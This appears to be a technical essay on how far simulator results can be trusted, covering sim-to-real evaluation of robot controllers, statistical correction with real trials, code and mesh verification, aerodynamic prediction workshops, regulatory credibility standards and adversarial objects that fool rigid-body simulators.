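Suppose three controllers succeed 80, 70 and 30 percent of the time in the world. If a simulator scores them at 50, 60 and 20 percent, it reverses the first two, which differ by 10 points in real success. The controllers' largest violations are 0.10, 0.10 and 0, so MMRV, the mean of the three, is 0.07. If a second simulator scores them at 20, 60 and 50 percent, it ranks the best controller last. The largest violations are then 0.50, 0.10 and 0.50, and MMRV is 0.37. An engineer who trusted the first simulator would choose a controller that still succeeds 70 percent of the time,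 10 points less than the best one.

Correlation and ranking errors don't show whether a simulator's success rates are accurate. A simulator that halved every real success rate would still have a perfect correlation and no ranking errors. An engineer could use it to choose between two controllers, but not to decide whether either one is reliable enough to use.

Both measures are also imprecise when there are few controllers. A correlation of 0.9 measured on four controllers is compatible with a true value between about −0.45 and nearly 1, by a standard approximation.

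### Robot arms

Picking up objects is harder to simulate than driving around them, because success depends on friction and contact. Recent controllers for robot arms are mostly vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They usually learn from recordings of people operating real robots, so they can also make mistakes in a simulator because its images look different from real ones.

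Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks, to test such controllers. To match the robot's motion, they replayed recorded commands in simulation and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the joints until the simulated hand followed the real one. To match its appearance, they pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colors and textures onto the objects and the arm. On three tasks with one robot, six controllers had an average $r$ of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056. When they randomized the scene's appearance instead of matching it, the average $r$ was 0.778.

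The success rates were less accurate than the ranking. In a test with drawers, simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 14 percentage points even with the best visual settings. One controller never succeeded with the simulator's original arm colors but succeeded 29 percent of the time with one of the adjusted versions. It was sensitive to the real arm's appearance too. When the researchers wrapped the physical arm in gift paper, this controller's performance dropped more than that of another controller that had been less sensitive in simulation.

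Those controllers are now old, and SIMPLER has done worse with newer ones. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using five recent controllers, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The average correlation was 0.402 for SIMPLER, 0.725 for VLA-Arena and 0.785 for REALM. MMRV was 0.128, 0.060 and 0.030, respectively. The study also used a different robot and its own tasks, so the newer controllers alone don't explain the drop from 0.924.

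It also examined whether controllers fail for the same reasons in simulation as in the world. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by a changed layout, while new lighting or a reworded instruction mattered less. Only REALM reproduced this order. In VLA-Arena, layout changes hurt performance far more than unfamiliar objects did, so an engineer relying on it would have worked on the wrong weakness.

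Many papers still report scores on LIBERO, an older set of simulated tasks that the best controllers have nearly mastered. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that some controllers reach top scores on it without earlier training on robots, and that no single benchmark is accepted as the standard. A software update can also change the results. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) reports that moving LIBERO to a newer version of the physics engine MuJoCo altered the starting scene of one task, and the same controller's successes rose from 11 to 37 out of 50 attempts.

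### Scenes rebuilt from video

Researchers can now reconstruct a simulated scene from a recording of the real place instead of building it by hand. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a video of two to five minutes. A program fits many small colored discs to the video until they reproduce the view from every camera position. It also extracts a solid surface from the discs so that a physics engine can compute collisions. A neural network turns photographs of objects into 3D models. A new scene takes less than an hour, including under 20 minutes of human work.

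The team rebuilt six real scenes in simulation and ran each controller 20 times in the real scene and 50 times in the simulated copy. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 across the scenes, and the lowest was 0.81. On the simulated benchmark LIBERO, nearly all of these controllers had scored between 90 and 95 percent, although their real performance ranged from poor to good.

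To get these results, the team first had to train each controller briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations, recorded in 15 other scenes, because small differences in light and shadow still disrupted the controllers. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the controllers reliably, but too much training lowered it again. The 2026 comparison of three simulators found a similar pattern with REALM. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement with reality. With 20, the controllers' weaknesses in simulation matched their real ones less closely than with no extra training. The researchers think the controllers had started to overfit to the simulator.

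PolaRiS uses default values for friction and contact, and its tests include only rigid objects. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) applies a similar approach to soft toys and rope. It tested controllers at several points in their training. For one controller, simulated and real success both peaked after 5,000 training steps and fell sharply by 7,000. In other cases the simulated trend matched the real one but the success rates differed, partly because the team ran only 16 to 27 trials per version of a controller.

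### Video models as simulators

A video model can replace the physics engine. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a version of the video generator Veo 2 further trained on robot recordings. The model receives the first image from each of the robot's four cameras and the controller's chosen movements, then generates the images that should follow. The controller uses those images to choose its next movements, and the cycle continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and decide whether the robot succeeded.

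The team tested eight versions of a controller on five tasks for a two-armed robot and checked the simulator's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low. It also predicted which changes to a scene would most reduce the best controller's performance. Across four kinds of change, such as a new background or an unfamiliar object, $r$ was 0.86 and MMRV was 0.06.

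A video model can also test a robot in scenes that would be dangerous to set up. In one generated scene, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors lying on it. The team reproduced the behavior on a real robot with props. The model still has trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects, and objects sometimes appear from nowhere.

Other video models err in the opposite direction. *ProWorld* (2026) describes "interaction hallucination", in which the robot misses an object but the video shows it lifting the object anyway. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured how this affects scores, using a physics simulator in place of the real world. For the older video models it tested, the fitted line was

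$$\text{predicted success} = 0.919 \times \text{true success} + 0.087.$$

A controller that succeeds 10 percent of the time would therefore score about 18 percent, and one that succeeds 90 percent of the time would score about 91 percent. Weak controllers fail more often, so the model has more chances to show a failure as a success. As with the thin-ribbed brackets, the worst designs get the largest overestimates. DreamTrue's own model, which was trained further to make its videos follow the robot's actions, reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

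If another AI system judges the videos, it adds its own errors. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that its automated judge was more lenient than people. A language model sometimes gave success or near-success scores to videos in which almost nothing moved.

Reported correlations have nevertheless become very high. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six controllers on 90 matched sessions each and found an $r$ of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. But its video model received each controller's sequence of actions and only predicted the outcome. In the Veo test, the controller reacted to generated images, so a mistake in one image could affect every later movement. Jain and colleagues tested the open video model Ctrl-World in this harder way in 2025, and it clearly misranked their controllers, with an MMRV of 0.22.

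### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A simulator with wrong success rates can still help to estimate the right ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a controller in many simulated scenes and repeat a small random sample of them in the world. Let $f$ be the simulated result of a trial and $y$ the real result, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. With $N$ simulated trials and $n$ paired ones, a simple form of their estimate is

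$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(y_i - f_i).$$

Suppose a controller succeeds in 70 percent of 2,000 simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 36 times in simulation and 29 times in the world, or 72 and 58 percent. The simulator overstates success by 14 points on these pairs, so the estimated real-world success rate is 70 − 14 = 56 percent. This is slightly below the real result of 58 percent because the 50 scenes were a little easier than average in simulation. Any constant bias in the simulator cancels out, so the simulator only contributes information about whether the real trials happened to be easy or hard.

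How much this helps depends on the correlation between $f$ and $y$ across trials. We can multiply the simulator's contribution by a coefficient $\beta$. With unlimited simulated trials, the variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_y^2 - 2\beta r\,\sigma_y\sigma_f + \beta^2\sigma_f^2\right),$$

where $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated results. The best choice is $\beta = r\sigma_y/\sigma_f$, which reduces the variance to

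$$\frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\,(1-r^2).$$

This is the standard result for control variates, and *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) uses it in another robotics problem. Real trials alone would need $n/(1-r^2)$ runs to be equally precise. The simple estimate above uses $\beta = 1$, which can make it less precise than real trials alone if the correlation is low. The table shows how many real trials alone would match the precision of 50 real trials combined with simulation, assuming that $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_f$ are equal.

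| Correlation across trials | Worth with the best $\beta$ | Worth with $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55 trials | 36 trials |
| 0.5 | 67 trials | 50 trials |
| 0.8 | 139 trials | 125 trials |
| 0.95 | 513 trials | 500 trials |

When the correlation between simulated and real scores is 0.3, even a billion simulated trials add as much information as five real ones. Past a certain point, more simulation doesn't help, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of trials run both in simulation and in the real world.

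Badithela and colleagues tested this on a robot arm. They took a controller that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate and tried it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They gave partial credit for a successful grasp and averaged each object's scores over several starting positions. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72, and using simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25 percent. For a more general controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20 percent. When they left out the hardest starting position for that controller, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer reduced the number of real trials needed. The controller did well from the other positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that were left.

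The formula would allow savings of $r^2$, or 52 and 35 percent in the first two cases. The actual savings were smaller partly because the method uses $\beta = 1$ and because its confidence intervals are valid even for small samples, which makes them wider. The guarantee assumes that the extra simulated scenes come from the same population as the real ones. The team had to build the extra scenes with objects from online libraries, which may differ from the toys on their table.

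A learned correction can sometimes raise a low correlation between simulated and real results. *Sim2Val* (2025) tested how closely a four-legged robot followed speed commands and found a correlation of 0.07 between simulated and real trials. A correction learned from 50 pairs of simulated and real trials, which predicted the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed, raised the correlation to 0.62. Matching the resulting precision without simulation would have taken 38 percent more real tests.

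These correlations compare trials of one controller, whereas those for SIMPLER and PolaRiS compare different controllers. The two kinds of correlation can differ greatly. Suppose one controller succeeds in 90 percent of trials and another in 30 percent, both in simulation and in the world. The simulator ranks them correctly, but if it doesn't predict which particular trials will fail, it can't reduce the number of real trials needed to measure either controller's success rate.

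### Controllers optimized against the simulator

Most of the controllers in the robot-arm tests had learned from real recordings. Apart from the brief extra training, nobody had optimized them to score well in the simulator used to evaluate them. A correlation of 0.9 may not last if engineers start using that simulator's score for reinforcement learning. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar controllers may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the simulator.

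The correlation can fall even without exploitation, because optimization pushes all the controllers toward high simulated scores and leaves less variation between them. Suppose real performance follows the simulated score along a straight line with constant random scatter, and the correlation $r$ is 0.9. If the spread of simulated scores shrinks to a third while the scatter stays the same, $r$ drops to 0.57. Exploitation lowers it further, because the remaining differences in score come increasingly from simulation error.

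*Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) compares mild and strong optimization inside a learned simulator. It takes controllers that imitate demonstrations and trains them further in the simulator, with a limit on how far their actions can depart from the original ones. This training consistently improved performance under a moderate limit, but under a loose limit the controllers did worse than with imitation alone. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead gives less weight to simulated runs that the video model has probably hallucinated. It outperformed similar methods without this protection, though only on LIBERO.

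Training in simulation can still produce large real gains. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a learned simulator raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4 to 75.1 percent. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested a controller on a real robot at several points during reinforcement learning in simulation, and real success generally rose with simulated success. The training also included real demonstrations, which kept the controller close to behavior that works in the world.

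A controller can improve while the simulator's estimate of its performance becomes less accurate. Suppose a simulator overstates existing controllers' success rates by 10 points. Training then raises one controller's success rate from 70 to 95 percent in simulation, but only from 60 to 65 percent in the world. An engineer who applied the old correction would expect 85 percent in the world. Fifty new paired trials would show a gap of about 30 points, but only if the engineer runs them with the new controller after training ends.

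## How is a simulator tested before its verdicts are trusted?

A robotics team can measure a simulator's error by repeating fifty simulated trials on a real robot, but engineers can't build fifty airliners or implant fifty untested heart valves to do the same. They test the simulator first, in a set order. They look for bugs in the program, then estimate the numerical error of the particular calculation, and only then compare the result with an experiment. If they began with the experiment, errors from a bug and a coarse mesh could offset the error in the equations and make wrong equations look right.

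### Making up the answer first

One way to find bugs in a simulator is to give it a problem with a known exact solution. Roy (2004) points out in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* that complex equations have few such solutions, and that these solutions often involve significant simplifications. If fluid fills the gap between two flat plates and one plate slides, the fluid's velocity changes along a straight line from one plate to the other. The term for internal friction is then zero, so a simulator could multiply that term by the wrong number and still pass.

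The method of manufactured solutions reverses the procedure. The engineer makes up an answer and works out which problem it solves. Take a heated rod of length 1 whose ends stay at zero degrees. Its temperature $u$ satisfies $-k\,u'' = q$, where $k$ is the conductivity and $q$ is the heat supplied at each point. If the engineer chooses $u = \sin(\pi x)$, the heat must be

$$q(x) = -k\,\frac{d^2}{dx^2}\sin(\pi x) = k\pi^2\sin(\pi x).$$

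The engineer enters this $q$ and checks whether the program returns $\sin(\pi x)$. The test concerns only the mathematics, so nobody has to heat a real rod this way.

A program can get close to the right answer and still have a bug. Suppose the program divides the rod into equal intervals and uses a second-order method, so halving their length should cut the error to a quarter. The table shows the error in the middle of the rod, where the exact temperature is 1, for a correct program and one with a bug that makes the conductivity 1 percent too high.

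| Intervals | Error of the correct program | Error with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.0083 | −0.0017 |
| 20 | +0.0021 | −0.0079 |
| 40 | +0.0005 | −0.0094 |

With ten intervals, the faulty program is more accurate than the correct one because the bug offsets most of the numerical error. Using more intervals exposes the bug, since the correct program's error falls by a factor of four with each refinement while the faulty program's error grows toward 1 percent.

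Roy ranks ways of checking a program by strictness. In the least strict, an expert judges whether the output seems right. In the strictest, which Roy recommends, the error must shrink at the rate theory predicts as the mesh is refined. In one example, two airflow programs solved a manufactured problem on five meshes, from 9 by 9 points to 129 by 129, and both showed about second-order accuracy, as predicted.

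According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. Blind tests in the report also showed which kinds of mistake it misses. Roy adds that each option in the program that changes the equations needs its own manufactured problem, and that in 2004 the treatment of abrupt changes such as shock waves was still an open research question. Collisions are abrupt changes too, and Sims's jumping creatures got their false energy from collision code. The method works best on smooth physics, and a program can pass it and still have bugs elsewhere that an optimizer would find.

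### The grid convergence index

Roy says engineers can generally verify the code once for a given set of options, but must estimate the numerical error again for every simulation that differs significantly from earlier ones. Repeating the estimate is hardly practical when an optimizer scores thousands of designs, but the engineer can at least do it for the winning design.

Numerical error comes from rounding, from stopping an iterative solver before it converges, and from the finite mesh or time step. The first two errors are usually easy to make small. When engineers measure how fast the mesh error shrinks as they refine the mesh, Roy advises keeping each of the first two below a hundredth of it.

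Suppose an airflow simulator gives a wing a drag coefficient of 0.0360 on a coarse mesh, 0.0312 with cells half as wide, and 0.0300 after another halving. If the error is proportional to $h^p$, where $h$ is the cell width and $p$ is the observed order, each halving divides the error by $2^p$. The changes between successive results shrink by the same factor, so

$$2^p = \frac{0.0360-0.0312}{0.0312-0.0300} = 4, \qquad p = 2.$$

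Further halvings would lower the drag by a quarter of 0.0012, then by a quarter of that, and so on. These changes add up to 0.0004, so the estimate for an infinitely fine mesh is

$$0.0300 - \frac{0.0012}{2^2-1} = 0.0296.$$

In *Perspective*, Patrick Roache proposed a grid convergence index so that engineers would report such studies in a uniform way. It takes the estimated error as a share of the finest result and multiplies it by a safety factor, here 1.25:

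$$\text{GCI} = 1.25 \times \frac{0.0012/0.0300}{2^2-1} \approx 1.7\%.$$

The engineer would report a drag coefficient of 0.0300 with a numerical uncertainty of 0.0005. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* recommends a safety factor of 1.25 for studies with at least three meshes and 3 for studies with only two. The factor of 3 would give an uncertainty of 4 percent here. It also explains that the difference between two results is an unreliable error estimate because refining the mesh only slightly can make that difference small.

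The index assumes that the error shrinks regularly. To check this, NPARC Alliance suggests calculating a second index from the two coarser meshes and dividing it by $2^p$ times the first. The ratio should be close to 1. But if $p$ comes from the same three meshes, the ratio always equals the finest mesh's result divided by the middle mesh's, which is 0.96 here, whether or not the error shrinks regularly. A fourth mesh can test the assumption. If the error shrinks regularly, halving the cell width again should give a result of about 0.0297. In three dimensions, that mesh has eight times as many cells as the finest of the other three, which is why many studies stop at three.

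### Comparison with an experiment

Suppose a wind tunnel then gives the same wing a drag coefficient of 0.0310, accurate to within 0.0003. The simulated value of 0.0300 is 0.0010 too low. The mesh contributes an uncertainty of 0.0005, and inputs such as the exact airspeed contribute perhaps 0.0002. If these uncertainties are independent, they combine to

$$\sqrt{0.0005^2 + 0.0002^2 + 0.0003^2} \approx 0.0006.$$

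The equations therefore seem to understate the drag by between 0.0004 and 0.0016. The middle mesh's result, 0.0312, almost exactly matches the wind tunnel's, so an engineer who skipped the mesh study might have stopped there and called the simulator validated.

The accuracy of the experiment matters just as much. If the wind tunnel were accurate only to within 0.0020, the same simulator would agree with it within the uncertainty. Inaccurate measurements make validation easier to pass, so a claim of agreement means little unless it comes with the uncertainties of both the simulation and the experiment.

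An optimizer compares designs, so the simulator mainly needs to get the differences between them right. *DrivAerRim* (2026), which provides 904 simulated cases for studying car wheel aerodynamics, tested this with four turbulence models. All four correctly predicted that closing the wheel rims would reduce drag, but only two came close to the measured reduction. An optimizer using either of the other two would still close the rims, but it could misjudge how much extra weight or brake heat the lower drag justified.

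If the comparison reveals a model-form error, engineers can try to correct for it. The discrepancy term that Kennedy and O'Hagan introduced in 2001 is the standard tool. In simplified form, Kennedy and O’Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, write a measurement under conditions $x$ as

$$y(x) = \eta(x,\theta) + \delta(x) + \epsilon.$$

Here $\eta$ is the simulator's output with its best parameters $\theta$, $\delta$ is the discrepancy that remains even then, and $\epsilon$ is measurement error. One of the paper's examples used data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia.

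The data may not be enough to separate the simulator's parameter $\theta$ from the correction $\delta$. Suppose a bracket's tip sags by $2F + 0.1F^2$ under a load $F$, while the simulator assumes a sag of $\theta F$. Setting $\theta = 2$ and $\delta = 0.1F^2$ fits tests at loads up to 4 perfectly, but so does setting $\theta = 2.2$ and $\delta = 0.1F^2 - 0.2F$. The usual statistical form of $\delta$ returns toward zero far from the data, so at a load of 8 the two versions would predict sags of about 16 and 17.6, when the true value is 22.4. The correction is useful between tested conditions but much less useful beyond them. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017) cites work by Tuo and Wu showing that the method can also produce unreasonable parameter estimates.

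### Drag predictions from many teams

A team that already knows the measured value can keep adjusting its mesh and turbulence model until its prediction matches. In a blind test, teams submit their predictions before they see the measurement.

The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) has held drag prediction workshops since 2001, some of them blind. *Observations on CFD Verification and Validation from the AIAA Drag Prediction Workshops* (Morrison, Kleb and Vassberg) reviews the first five. At the first, 18 participants with 13 different programs submitted 38 solutions for the wing and body of an airliner. At a fixed lift, their drag predictions spanned 270 counts, while industry's goal was to be within one count. A count is 0.0001 in the drag coefficient, so the entire drag in the wing example above is 300 counts.

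The organizers of that workshop had chosen a shape with published data from three wind tunnels, so it wasn't blind. In 2006, participants submitted predictions for a modified shape before its wind tunnel tests. The 2009 workshop was fully blind, and the tests followed in early 2010. The scatter between programs, as a share of total drag, was almost the same in 2003, 2006 and 2009. It fell clearly only in 2012, when participants ran their programs on meshes built from one common set of points, so differences between meshes had evidently caused much of the scatter. Studies of the 2003 case had already found that mesh size mattered more than the choice of turbulence model.

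Today's programs agree well with one another in cruise but poorly beyond it. In 2022, 18 teams submitted 33 sets of results for NASA's Common Research Model, a public airliner shape. Tinoco and Keye, in *Drag Predictions at and beyond Cruise for the Common Research Model*, shifted the lift and pitching moment curves so that they passed through one measured point. The curves were then essentially identical up to a lift coefficient of about 0.57, above the design value of 0.50. At higher angles of attack, where shock waves make the air separate from the wing, the curves diverged. At 4.25 degrees, the predicted lift coefficients differed by 0.05.

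The steeper angles matter for safety because the aircraft's tendency to pitch up or down changes suddenly there. Only five solutions matched the test data beyond this change at the workshop before the 2022 one, according to AIAA's *CFD Drag Prediction Workshop VII (DPW-7)* (2024). A few did so again in 2022. Tinoco and Keye ask why these solutions succeeded when they modeled the flow as steady and the real flow was unsteady. Until someone explains this, a good match at high angles could be luck.

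Agreement between programs doesn't show that they are right. Tinoco and Keye describe a persistent error in which simulations predict too much lift near the rear edge of the outer wing. They ruled out a mistake in the geometry but could not explain the error. Comparing the programs with each other would not have revealed it. Morrison and colleagues warn that the average of all submitted solutions isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

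The wind tunnel value may also be the wrong target. To attract more participants, the organizers let them simulate an aircraft in open air, without the tunnel's walls or the support that holds the model, and treat the air next to the surface as turbulent everywhere. Even a perfect simulator's result would then differ from the measurement. For this reason, Morrison and colleagues say the workshops are not strict validation. AIAA's *DPW-8 & AePW-4 Workshop Update* (2024) describes plans to address this at the eighth workshop, scheduled for June 2026. One group would study the effects of the tunnel and the support, and another would look for the sources of scatter.

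### Wings near stall, cars and molecules

Another series of workshops deals with high-lift conditions, in which an aircraft extends its flaps to land and flies close to the angle at which its wing stalls. At the fourth workshop, standard turbulence models gave widely different results near stall and generally failed to predict the effect of changing the flap angle. This is a problem for an optimizer, which would have to rely on those predictions to choose a flap angle.

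More detailed methods, which simulate the larger turbulent eddies directly, look more promising. NASA wants them to predict maximum lift to within 5 percent, which it considers as accurate as certification flight tests. But a group testing these methods for the fifth High Lift Prediction Workshop in 2024 had trouble with the transition from smooth to turbulent flow. The group thought its results might converge on finer meshes, but said it was unclear whether they would converge to the correct answer. That is, the numerical error might vanish and leave a model-form error of unknown size.

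Carmakers and their suppliers have a similar workshop. *A joint error metric for scoring CFD against wind tunnel data* (Hetmann and Mockett, 2026) combines each entry's errors in pressure, air velocity and force into one number. It divides each deviation from the experiment by the typical spread between participants for that kind of measurement. The score is good for comparing entries, but a designer can't use it to judge whether the error is small enough for a particular decision, because it measures error relative to how much the participants disagreed.

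In the CACHE challenges, teams pick molecules that they predict will bind to a protein, and a laboratory tests the picks. The first challenge used part of LRRK2, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease, and no molecule was known to bind to that part. *CACHE Challenge #1* (2024) reports that 23 teams chose 1,955 molecules, of which 73, or 3.7 percent, bound in a first test. After a second round with similar molecules, two different kinds of test confirmed binding for only seven chemical families, all of which bound weakly. The methods are now several years old and the target was hard, so the hit rate is a poor guide to how current programs would perform on easier targets. But the challenge did measure how often a molecule binds once a program has picked it from a large library, which is what a drug company needs to know.

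### Matching the evidence to the cost of being wrong

How much evidence a simulator needs depends on what it will be used for. One that is good enough to compare phone stands may not be good enough to approve a heart valve. Several official rules now tie the evidence required to what would happen if the simulator were wrong.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published the most influential of these, the standard V&V 40, for medical devices in 2018. A company first states the question it wants to answer and the context of use, meaning what the simulator will contribute to the answer. It then rates the model risk by how much the decision depends on the simulator and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The higher the risk, the more thorough the verification and validation must be.

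Suppose a company makes a knee implant in ten sizes and uses a simulator to find the weakest one, which it then breaks on a test machine. If the simulator is wrong, the company may test the wrong size, but the design still has to pass a physical test before patients receive it. If the company drops the physical test and relies on the simulated strength, a wrong decision would do the same harm, but the simulator would have much more influence on that decision. If a simulator wrongly passes 10 percent of weak implants and a physical test would catch 95 percent of those, only 0.5 percent of weak implants get through both, compared with 10 percent without the physical test.

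In November 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its final guidance on the credibility of computational models in medical device submissions. It builds on V&V 40 and describes which kinds of evidence a company can offer, from code verification to comparisons with clinical data. Like all FDA guidance, it is nonbinding. It covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms, such as a finite-element program, but not models that only learn from data, such as a neural network trained to replace that program. For drugs, the FDA proposed a similar approach to AI models in a January 2025 draft, which also rates a model by its influence and by the consequences of a wrong decision.

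NASA developed its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The first version appeared in 2008, and NASA revised it in 2016 and 2024. It too calls for an assessment of how much a decision depends on the simulation and how bad the consequences of an error would be. The 2016 version rates credibility on eight factors, such as validation, the quality of the input data and the model's record in earlier uses, each on a scale from 0 to 4. The separate ratings let a manager see, for example, that a simulator has been thoroughly verified but has never been used for anything like the present problem.

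Manufacturers of automated vehicles need simulation because many dangerous situations are too rare or too risky to test on the road. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, lets them include virtual tests in their safety case only if they show that the simulation is credible. They have to document what it can do, how accurately it reproduces physical tests, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. They must also assess what a simulation error could do to people and how much the results influence the vehicle's design. UN Regulation No. 171, which took effect in 2024, applies similar principles to driver assistance systems that a human must supervise.

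Under these rules, a company must assess how much the simulator influences a decision, and an optimizer greatly increases that influence. An engineer who draws a bracket and simulates it once uses the simulator only to accept or reject that design, whereas an optimizer that tries 100,000 brackets uses the simulator's results to shape every detail of the winner. A company that validated its simulator for the first use would have to rate the risk again for the second, even though the program and the bracket's job are the same.

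### The objection from open systems

Some philosophers and earth scientists reject the word "validation". In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argue that nobody can establish the truth of a model of a natural system. They were concerned with models that officials used for public decisions, such as where to bury nuclear waste.

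Natural systems are open, meaning their behavior depends on things the model leaves out or that nobody has measured, such as the cracks in a body of rock. A correct prediction doesn't show that a model of such a system is right, because two errors may cancel or two quite different models may fit all the data. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in an input instead of the theory. Observations can therefore confirm a model to some degree but never verify it, in the sense of proving it true. A programmer can still check whether a program solves its equations.

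Engineers can accept nearly all of this, because they validate a simulator only for a stated use. They call a bracket program validated if its predictions came close enough to the measured strength of certain brackets under certain loads to support a stated decision. They don't have to claim that steel obeys the program's equations exactly, which they know is false.

Engineers can build the same bracket twenty times and break every copy under a controlled load. Geologists can't run a comparable test on a waste repository before it is used, because it has to last for thousands of years. But a bracket on a wall is also an open system, since its bolts may be loose and people may lean on the pump it holds.

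When a simulator is validated for a stated use, somebody still has to judge whether a new case falls under that use. Even a precise-sounding use such as "wall brackets up to 400 grams" includes thin-ribbed brackets that people seldom draw or test. Oreskes and colleagues worried that the word "validated" would give the public too much confidence in a model. The word can also give too much confidence to an engineer who reads it in a manual and then uses the program with an optimizer.

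### Validation on ordinary designs

Validation cases are normally conventional designs. The drag workshops choose public shapes that are simple enough to simulate accurately, and NASA's Common Research Model represents a typical modern airliner. This makes sense because wind tunnel models are expensive and a familiar shape lets many teams compare results over many years.

Engineers' familiarity with the test shapes also improves the results. In 2022, some teams let their programs refine the mesh automatically wherever the flow seemed to need it. Tinoco and Keye saw little benefit over fixed meshes, and noted that engineers had spent decades developing rules for meshing these shapes. They expect automatic refinement to help with unfamiliar shapes and flows. So part of the accuracy that the workshops measure comes from engineers' knowledge of where an airliner needs small cells. An optimizer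 that meshes 10,000 unusual wings by a fixed rule doesn't benefit from that knowledge.

As a partial exception, the organizers of the 2006 workshop designed two simple wings without a body, making the second by optimizing the first for a single flight condition. Morrison and colleagues report that the programs agreed better on these wings than on complete wing-body shapes, especially on coarse meshes. But agreement between programs is a weaker test than agreement with measurements, as the excess lift near the rear edge showed, and an optimizer has few ways to produce anything strange with a simple wing.

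The CACHE challenge came closer to testing what a search produces, because the laboratory tested only molecules that a team's method had selected. Aircraft engineers could do the same by testing some of an optimizer's winning wings in the wind tunnel alongside the conventional one. Each wing would cost far more than a molecule from a supplier's catalog, but even a few would show whether the simulator's error on the winners resembles its error on wings designed by people.

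## What happens when a design is unlike anything the simulator was tested on?

Engineers validate simulators mostly on conventional designs, but an optimizer's objective doesn't favor staying close to those. Simulators still score some strange designs accurately, and they sometimes make large errors on designs that look ordinary.

### Where the validated domain ends

A manual might describe the bracket program's validated domain, the range over which someone has checked it against experiment, by limits on a few dimensions, such as ribs 1 to 6 mm thick and 10 to 80 mm long. Suppose the tests behind those limits included one rib 1 mm thick and 10 mm long, and another 6 mm thick and 80 mm long. A rib 1 mm thick and 80 mm long is within both limits. But a flat strip of thickness $t$ and length $L$, with ends that are free to rotate, buckles at a compressive stress of

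$$\sigma = \frac{\pi^2 E}{12}\left(\frac{t}{L}\right)^2,$$

where $E$, the stiffness of steel, is about 200,000 megapascals. The two tested ribs would buckle at roughly 1,600 and 900 megapascals. The steel yields at 250, long before that, so a program that leaves out buckling predicts their strength correctly. The third rib buckles at 26 megapascals, about a tenth of the stress at which the program expects it to fail.

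Engineers can deal with this case by also limiting $t/L$, because they know about buckling, but they can't set a limit for an effect that nobody has thought of.

When designs have many parameters, even simple limits on each parameter exclude almost all of them. Suppose a bracket has 40 independent dimensions and the maker has tested 20 brackets. For any one dimension, a new bracket from the same source has a 90 percent chance of falling between the smallest and largest tested values. The chance that it does so for all 40 is only 2 percent. A maker who enforced these limits would reject nearly every new bracket, including ordinary ones that the program predicts well.

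### A ball that fools a rigid-body simulator

Robotics simulators often treat hard objects as infinitely stiff because this makes the calculation much faster. These rigid-body simulators need only an object's outer shape and ten numbers: one for its mass, three for its center of mass, and six for how the mass is spread around that center.

Ramakrishnan, Levin and Jacobson (2025), in *Rigid Body Adversarial Attacks*, looked for objects that this simplification gets wrong. They divided a uniform ball into 9,056 small blocks and let an optimizer change each block's stiffness, its density and how much it bulges sideways when squeezed. The optimizer could also make interior blocks empty. The stiffness had to stay between that of a hard plastic and that of tungsten carbide, so that an engineer might reasonably treat the ball as rigid. The surface and the ten numbers had to stay the same, but the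 optimizer still had a lot of freedom, with tens of thousands of quantities to vary and only ten to match. It used a more detailed simulator, which lets objects deform, to make the new ball's motion as different as possible from the original's.

In the rigid-body simulator, the ordinary ball and the altered ball both bounce off a basketball backboard and drop through the hoop. In the deformable simulator, the altered ball hits the rim and bounces out. The optimizer worked only on the first bounce, but the later contacts with the rim made the difference much larger. In another scene, where a block hits a stack of three others, the stack stays up with ordinary blocks but falls over with altered ones.

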